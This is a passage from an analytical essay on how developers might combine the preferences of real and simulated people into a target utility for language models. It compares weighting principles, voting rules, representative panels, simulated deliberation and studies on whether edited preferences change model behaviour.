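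The questions also have weights, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Qiu measures agreement as an average over questions, weighting each by how likely the developer is to sample it. If half the outcomes on a list concern politics, a target can score well by getting politics right and health wrong. The bound applies only to the population the sample came from, so it doesn't protect against a bad sampling frame. Sampling doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem either, since Qiu proves similar impossibility results for rules that use only a sample of people's preferences.

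### One person, one group or the worst off

The most familiar principle is to give every person equal weight, which doesn't require the developer to sort people into groups. However, a small group with unusual preferences may then hardly affect the target. Kim and colleagues address this with a rule that protects each group's share of influence without identifying its members, but it still takes the panel's proportions as given.

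Giving each group equal weight protects small groups more, much as the US Senate does for small states. If one group has 90% of the population and another has 10%, each member of the smaller group counts nine times as much as each member of the larger one. However, the result depends on where the developer draws the boundaries between groups. Splitting one of two groups in half raises its combined weight from a half to two thirds, even if nobody's preferences change.

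Large international datasets often use some version of this principle. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 21 language models from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They recruited samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Elsewhere, they ran 33 national studies with quotas to give each region of the world similar representation, because most of the recruitment platform's other workers were in Europe and North America. The sample is more varied than an ordinary pool of online workers, but it doesn't match the world's population, and everyone in it speaks English.

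A third principle gives priority to whichever group is worst off. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward function for each group and then train the model to maximize the lowest group's expected reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. They don't need to know the groups in advance because they find them with the same kind of clustering that Aouad and colleagues tried.

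They motivate this by showing how badly a single reward function can serve a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, then fitted one reward function to everyone at different ratios of one group to the other.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
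| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage occurs by the time the ratio reaches 2:1. Beyond that ratio, the reward function predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss.

The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, and compared its replies with those of the original model. On three datasets, the MaxMin version won 56 to 60% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences, while a model trained on a single reward with a 10:1 ratio won 45 to 46%. The majority did about as well under MaxMin as under the single reward. Each figure is uncertain by roughly 14 points either way because there were 50 test prompts, but the minority's gain appeared in all three datasets.

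Suppose we apply the principle to the ten-persona panel, treating the three types as groups and using range-normalized utilities. B is the best single outcome because its lowest utility is 0.05, while A and C each give some group 0. A lottery that chooses A 33% of the time, B 23% and C 44% does much better, giving every group an expected utility of 0.45. The drawback of the principle is that C then has the highest probability, although it is the favourite of one persona and the last choice of six.

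Group size makes no difference under this principle, so a group with 1% of the population has as strong a claim as one with 60%. "Worst off" here means the group that the model satisfies least, which could be a wealthy group with unusual tastes. The principle seems acceptable for the style of a chatbot's replies, where a small concession can please a minority with little harm to others. For public outcomes, it could let a small, hard-to-please group determine a policy for everyone. A developer who wants to help poor people would do better to give their welfare extra weight directly.

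### Guarantees for every group

Measuring what each group gets against the best it could have got is a milder way to protect minorities. Brodkey and colleagues (October 2026) do this using distortion, which here means the utility a group would get from its own best fixed mix of replies divided by the utility it actually gets. Their method accepts a list of groups that may overlap, such as women and people over 50, and needs only one comparison from each person. It keeps a separate mix of replies for each group and gives each user a blend of the mixes for the groups they belong to. After each person's comparison, it updates the mixes for all of their groups.

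With enough data, every group gets the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved is the best possible for a population as a whole. The number of people required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to a group's size. Reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of the population therefore takes a total sample ten times as large as for a group that makes up 10%. The guarantee again weakens as people answer more consistently, but it is much stronger if a group's members want the same thing. When nearly all of them share a favourite reply, distortion approaches 1, the score of a perfect fixed mix.

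Their experiments also show how learning from the whole population can harm some groups within it. In the coffee test, serving one of four coffees at random gave the worst-served group a distortion of 1.12, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Nash learning raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than random choice did. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas rating six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with the groupwise method, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with random choice. Random choice did badly here partly because two of the answers were wrong.

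Tailored replies can't supply a single target for shared outcomes, but a developer could calculate each group's distortion under any proposed target. If a model always brings about B in the ten-persona panel, the distortion is 2 for P, 1 for Q and 20 for R, again with range-normalized utilities. Publishing these figures separately would show which groups are worse off under the chosen rule, which an average conceals.

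### Which population

All these principles assume that the developer has already decided which groups and members to consider. *Utility Engineering* simulated only Americans, although its outcomes include a fall in global poverty and Japan granting citizenship to some AI systems. Most of the people these outcomes would affect live outside the United States. A panel of Americans may well value American lives above others, so training on its answers could replace one national bias, like GPT-4o's, with another.

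A panel drawn from the world's population would include about eight Americans per 200 members. It would be fairer for judging global outcomes but poorly suited to deciding whether the Federal Reserve should raise interest rates. A model may also simulate people inaccurately if its training data contains little by or about them, so some members of a world panel could be caricatures. The developer could use different panels for different outcomes, each representing the people affected, but would then need a way to put the results on one scale, and someone would have to decide who is affected.

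Companies have a commercial reason to count only their users, and doing so is sensible for questions such as how long a reply should be, because users bear nearly all the consequences. It is much harder to defend for a target utility that an agent may act on in the world, because people who can't afford the product or refuse to use it may still be affected by what the agent does. Conitzer and colleagues' proposal to represent everyone the system affects seems the right starting point for such a target, though it is vague about who counts as affected.

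### What happens when the raters change

The PRISM data show that the choice of people can change which model wins. Kirk and colleagues found that Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, while a 7-billion-parameter Llama model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. These shifts partly reflect chance and the different subjects people chose to discuss. The ranking of the top ten models was very noisy in random samples of 100 people.

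They then tested what happens when one group chooses for another. They repeatedly drew samples from the US participants, had each sample pick the model with the highest average rating, and measured how much the wider population and various groups liked that model. Smaller samples tended to pick worse models. Samples of 100 men picked worse models for the population than samples of 100 representative people did. Samples of 100 white people picked better models for the population than 100 representative people did, but left non-white people worse off. A more uniform sample may identify the majority's favourite with less noise, which raises the average at the minority's expense. No model was participants' top choice in more than 45% of the conversations where it appeared.

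This experiment involved choosing among existing models. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained small Llama models on the PRISM ratings to see whether reweighting changes a model during training. They set quotas to match US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion, and selected raters by algorithmic sortition, a lottery over panels that meet the quotas. The lottery maximizes the smallest chance any rater has of being chosen.

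The team trained one model on only the 145 raters from a single panel drawn this way, and another on all 1,394 raters, each weighted by their chance of selection. For comparison, they also trained a model on all the raters without weights and another on 230 raters from PRISM's representative US sample. To evaluate the models, they had GPT-5.2 rank the replies to 3,000 questions. The questions were based on principles that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on in an earlier project.

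| Comparison of the 8-billion-parameter models | Win rate of the first |
|---|---|
| All raters, weighted, against all raters, unweighted | 52.0% |
| Panel of 145 against all raters, unweighted | 61.8% |
| Panel of 145 against the US sample of 230 | 57.6% |

Sana and colleagues take this as evidence that representative feedback brings a model closer to the public's values, but the 52% result supports a small effect at most. Even this gain may not come from demographics, because the weighted version, unlike the unweighted one, also gave each rater an equal base weight regardless of how many comparisons they supplied.

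The larger gain from the panel of 145 is hard to attribute to representation. Averaged over all possible panels, training on a panel has exactly the same objective as training on everyone with the weights, so the two versions should have performed similarly if representation were the main cause. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's US study, yet the panel beat a sample that was entirely American. The team tested only one panel, so the gain could be due to luck in the draw. It could also be due to repetition, because the model went through the panel's much smaller dataset about 20 times and the full one twice. The ranking stayed the same when the team shortened the panel's training so that its model changed as much as the others, which makes repetition a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out luck.

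More extreme changes in who gives the feedback have clearer effects. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender. They then trained seven models on feedback from one group at a time. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was almost as large. Training on women's ratings instead of men's reduced toxicity by 3.5 points.

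These are the effects of replacing one group entirely with another. If the effect is proportional, raising liberals' share of the feedback from 50% to 60% would change the score by only half a point. The method of combining the ratings mattered more, since averaging them reduced toxicity by 7 points more than taking a majority vote. Still, liberals and conservatives probably differ much more about carbon taxes than about the tone of a reply, so weights could matter more for a target utility.

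Ali and colleagues also found that people in the same group often disagreed. Agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Age, gender and party therefore leave much of the disagreement unexplained, and a panel can meet every demographic quota while misrepresenting what people value. Including a real person's stated values in each profile would address this more directly than finer demographic quotas. PRISM collected short statements of values from its participants, so a developer could build personas from them and check the personas' choices against the same people's ratings.

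## How much the rule changes the result in experiments, and what survives training

Four rules pick three different winners for the ten-persona panel, but that example is invented, so it can't show how often the choice of rule changes the winner in practice. Measuring that requires keeping the panel and the options fixed and changing only the rule. Few experiments do this, and their results range from almost no difference to a different winner on most questions.

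### Changing the rule with the panel fixed

Bakker and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of aggregation rules using a forerunner of the Habermas Machine. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, they trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to write statements on moral and political questions that a divided group could accept. A second model predicted how each member would rate each statement, and a formula combined the predictions into a group score. They compared three formulas: the utilitarian one takes the mean rating, the Bernoulli-Nash one multiplies the ratings, and the Rawlsian one takes the lowest rating.

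The mean, product and minimum of people's ratings can easily rank statements differently. Suppose four people rate one statement 7, 7, 7 and 1, and all rate another 5. The first has the higher mean (5.5 against 5), but the second has the higher product (625 against 343) and the higher minimum.

When real people judged the results, however, the choice of formula hardly mattered. Only one pair of formulas differed significantly, and in the opposite direction from what was expected. Ranking the candidates did help, since the full system beat a version without the ranking step. More than 70% of the time, people also preferred the full system's statements to those of a model that was only prompted. The choice of formula probably mattered little because all the candidates came from a model trained to please whole groups, so few of them would have delighted three people and appalled a fourth. Outcomes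 such as a national carbon tax are not filtered in this way, so the choice of formula could matter more for them.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, found larger effects with simulated jurors. Each juror has six weights, for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and ranks written replies by how well they fit those weights. Freedman set by hand how the weights vary among people of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, then drew juries of 30 from one century or equally from all three. The juries chose replies to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four rules: plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count and the Copeland rule. Freedman drew each type of jury 200 times and recorded the most frequent winner.

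| Jury | Average correlation between two jurors' rankings | Questions on which all four rules chose the same reply |
|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 0.73 to 0.85 | 3 of 3 |
| 20th century | 0.08 to 0.09 | 3 of 3 |
| 21st century | 0.40 to 0.50 | 1 of 3 |
| Mixed | 0.01 to 0.06 | 1 of 3 |

On both questions where the rules gave different winners for the mixed jury, plurality and instant runoff chose the 16th-century jury's favourite, while Borda and Copeland chose the 20th-century jury's. We would expect this if the 20th-century reply was a compromise that many jurors ranked second, because plurality and instant runoff give little credit for second places.

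Freedman suggests that the choice of rule may matter more when jurors are diverse. The results only partly support this. The 20th-century jurors agreed only slightly more than the mixed jurors did, yet all four rules gave them the same winner every time. Freedman drew their weights from two camps of equal size, whereas the mixed jury combined six. The number of camps may matter more than the average level of disagreement, but three questions are too few to tell.

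The random draw of jurors also changed the result. On marriage, the mixed jury's most frequent winner under instant runoff won in only 41% of the draws, so two such juries would choose different replies at least 63% of the time. Using only 30 personas is therefore at least as much of a concern for a developer as the choice of rule. The experiment involved no real people, and nobody retrained a model on the juries' choices.

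Two experiments described earlier also compared rules. Chooi and colleagues applied several rules to the same small samples of personas and statements, and found that plurality and the Schulze method sometimes picked statements that a large bloc of personas could justifiably veto. This result concerns fairness to blocs and gives little information about how often the winner changed. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, the Kemeny rule and win rates gave similar rankings, but each set of votes came from one model answering repeatedly as itself, which should produce more orderly preferences than a divided panel would.

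A target utility has to order the whole list, not just pick a winner. The persona experiment by Aouad and colleagues may be the best indication of the overall effect. If other panels are similar to theirs, replacing the mean utility with a pooled fit or the sign estimator reverses the order of roughly one pair in ten.

### Comparisons that include real voters

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compares simulated voters with real ones in participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. The real votes came from 180 students choosing among 24 projects for Zurich, and GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B each cast 180 votes on the same projects. Voters used four kinds of ballot, on which they could approve any number of projects, approve exactly five, rank their top five, or divide ten points among the projects they liked.

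The team compared the project rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Across ballots, tau averaged 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for Llama 2. Ignoring ties, two ballots therefore put about 91% of project pairs in the same order for the students, 86% for GPT-4 and 73% for Llama 2. These figures overstate the effect of the rule alone, because each ballot also required new votes, and an inconsistent voter may answer differently the second time.

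Replacing the real voters with language models changed the result more than changing the ballot did. GPT-4's collective ranking had a tau of 0.39 with the students' ranking. Personas built from the students' own survey answers raised this to 0.54, which still leaves about 23% of project pairs in the wrong order, compared with 9% when the students used a different ballot. For Llama 2, reversing the order of the projects in the prompt produced a ranking with a tau of −0.2 with the original. Both models are old, but the comparison suggests that improving the rule is not enough if the simulated voters are neglected.

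The rule can also affect how much harm a bad simulation does. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) used six language models and more than 50,000 voting personas to simulate voters in US presidential elections and in a 2023 participatory budget in Aarau, Switzerland. Individual personas made the same choice as their real counterparts in 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons in the US elections, but in only 5.7% on the longer Aarau ballot.

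Majumdar and colleagues compared three rules on the Aarau ballots. Utilitarian greedy funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, and a project wins if its supporters' parts can pay for it. Phragmén's rule also aims at proportional representation. Under the two proportional rules, the match between the simulated and real results averaged 69.9%, which the team reports as 31.6% higher than under utilitarian greedy. The advantage was 22.8% when the team compared equal numbers of winning projects.

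They conclude that fair rules are resilient to the models' errors. That may be right, but some of the resilience arises because votes of any kind have little effect on the result. Cheap projects need little support under equal shares, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. Even with 80% of the Aarau voters absent, 84% of the winning projects stayed the same. A rule that responds little to votes will limit how much badly simulated personas can distort the target, but it will also reduce the influence of well-simulated ones.

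Imperfect simulated answers can still be useful. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes an experiment with 67 policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between random pairs of policies, and the researchers fine-tuned six language models to act as the volunteers' digital twins. On choices withheld from training, the twins predicted individuals' preferences better than the assumption that everyone always sides with the candidate nearest their own politics. Adding the twins' predictions to a random sample of volunteers also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. The experiment compares ways of filling in missing votes, not rules for combining them, but it suggests that personas could sensibly be used to extend real people's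 answers to questions nobody has asked them.

### An experiment nobody appears to have run

None of these studies trained a model on the combined preferences and then changed the rule. The closest experiments, by Ali and colleagues on toxicity and by Maura-Rivero and colleagues on colours, looked at chatbot replies. In both, the method of combining preferences changed how the trained model replied, so a difference between rules can survive training. But nobody appears to have edited one model's preferences over outcomes toward several targets derived from the same panel.

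The experiment would be affordable:

1. Create 200 personas from real survey respondents, and have each compare 100 outcomes in every possible pair. Asking in both orders takes about two million answers.
2. Compute several targets from those answers, such as vote shares, majority labels, a pooled fit, and mean utilities under range and variance normalization.
3. Rescale the utility-based targets so that they imply equally confident choices on average. Otherwise the models might differ only in how decisive they are.
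4. Train several copies of the same model toward each target, with the same questions and settings but different random seeds.
5. Repeat one of the rules with a second panel from the same survey, to measure how much the draw of personas matters.
6. Test the copies on new pairs that the targets order differently.

The last step is essential because overall accuracy may not show which rule a model has learned. Suppose two targets disagree on 10% of pairs, and an edited model matches the first on 90.6% of all pairs, the accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues reported. It could match the second on anything from 81% to 99%, depending on where its errors fall. If it errs on more than half of the disputed pairs, it follows the second target more closely than the one its developer chose.

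The developer could also ask the personas' original respondents which option they prefer in each disputed pair. Their answers would show whether the rules give different results because the public is divided in a complicated way or because the model simulated some personas poorly.

### Whether discussion changes the panel's positions

The simulated assembly in *Utility Engineering* voted without discussion. Real citizens' assemblies usually deliberate first so that members can learn from one another. A developer might want personas to do the same, so that the aggregation rule combines their considered views instead of their first reactions.

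Jang and colleagues tested whether simulated discussion does this. Groups of six Korean personas, three on each side of a policy question, debated for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides. The contributions were respectful, and the personas increasingly responded to one another's arguments.

But most of this movement also occurred when personas heard no one else. In a control condition, each persona spoke for three rounds and saw only its own earlier remarks. In five of the six models tested, these groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion as the real debates. On six of seven questions, it also made little difference whether a group began unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other or evenly split. This suggests that discussion largely removes the influence of who is on the panel.

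Jang and colleagues then compared simulated discussion with a real 2017 deliberative poll in which South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They created 498 personas from participants' records of age, sex, province, occupation and party. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming, among those who took a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After speaking alone |
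|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |
| Range over six models | 29 to 89 | 34 to 63 | 31 to 49 | 28 to 49 |

The real panel's position hardly changed during its three-day session, though individual members may have changed their minds in both directions. The simulated panels' positions shifted by up to 18 points, and all six ended with a majority for stopping construction. A target made of majority labels would therefore have been wrong after discussion whichever model simulated the citizens, although before discussion it would have been right for the two models in the table.

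The simulated session was much simpler than the real one, which included expert presentations and moderators. The models had also learned that the real panel recommended resuming construction, but hiding the plant's name didn't bring any of them more than 2 points closer to the panel.

A small change to the prompt could nearly eliminate the effect of discussion. When Jang and colleagues restated a persona's starting position in one line, far fewer personas changed sides. In another test on the reactor question, 81 to 93% of personas changed sides when the researchers presented a counter-argument as the persona's own previous remark. When they attributed the same argument to another participant, fewer changed sides than when they gave no source. How far a panel moves therefore depends heavily on how the developer words the transcript.

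*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports a larger set of simulations, with 1,980 runs of five agents each, covering 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. A third of the runs omitted the discussion as a control. At the start and end of each run, every agent rated statements about the topic and ranked a set of policies. Flechtner measured the spread of opinion as the average distance between two members' answers. This distance fell from 18.8 to 17.6 in the human assemblies but rose slightly in the simulated groups, from about 6.5 to 6.8–6.9.

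Most of these agents had no assigned persona, which helps explain why they were so alike. In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave agents value profiles derived from real participants' answers. Their initial spread rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, so prompting can produce too much disagreement as well as too little. Discussion then made the agents' views on the background statements more similar but left their policy rankings as far apart as before. In the human assemblies, by contrast, the average correlation between two members' policy rankings rose by 0.10.

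The two studies seem to conflict, since Jang's personas changed their positions readily and Flechtner's hardly changed their rankings. This may be because the studies used different models, questions and measures, or because the detailed value profiles in Flechtner's pilot reminded agents of what they believed, much as Jang's one-line restatement did. Neither study's simulated panel shifted the way a human panel did. For now, it seems better to combine personas' initial answers than to let them talk first, and to leave deliberation to real people when there is money for it. Simulated debates could still supply arguments for those people to consider, a use Jang and colleagues think more promising.

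### From stated preferences to behaviour

Training may preserve the difference between two targets in a model's A-or-B answers without that difference affecting anything else the model does. The most thorough evidence for this is the experiment by Zhou and Ackerman, in which models wrote no better when the prize in a competition was funding for an outcome they preferred. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. In each of 8,400 matched pairs of prompts, one prize came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third.

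Three language-model judges compared the two pieces of writing in both orders without seeing the prizes. The 95% confidence interval for the high-utility prize's win rate is 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is small. The high-utility prize produced no reliable improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while an explicit appeal for effort produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28. Neither a larger gap in utility between the two prizes nor letting the models reason before writing essays helped.

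The models did react to some prizes. When the money would go to an obviously harmful cause, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for a competition that named no prize, so the consequence of winning could evidently affect the quality of their writing. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so values instilled by training may affect behaviour more easily than those that emerge unintended. This is mildly encouraging for utility editing, which is also a form of training, but safety training uses far more varied examples than the list of A-or-B questions used in utility editing.

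Effort is also probably the wrong thing to measure here. A developer who edits a model's utilities wants it to make different choices, and has no reason to want better essays for sponsors the model likes. An assistant that worked harder for causes it favoured would be worse in most respects. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or null effects on task performance. Preferences may therefore affect a model's decisions without making it work harder.

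But a model's decisions can also differ from its stated preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two using games in which a model's choices affect its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The researchers estimated each model's preferences from direct questions and used them to predict its choices in the final round, when it had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment, the effects of the mismatch varied by game and model.

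None of these studies tested edited models, so they don't contradict the generalization that Mazeika and colleagues reported. But that generalization was mostly to other stated preferences, namely new pairs of familiar outcomes and utilities for political policies. The one measure closer to behaviour was the edited model's answers to open-ended questions, which usually didn't match its utilities. It seems reasonable to expect editing to change a model's answers when someone asks it to compare outcomes, and probably some of its advice. Whether editing changes what an agent does during a long task is unknown.

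Once the models exist, the multi-target experiment could test with little extra work whether the choice of rule affects how they act. Each edited copy could act as an agent that divides a budget among projects whose outcomes the targets rank differently, using a prompt that never asks for a comparison. If copies trained toward different targets divide the money in the same way, the choice of rule has changed the models' stated preferences but not their actions.
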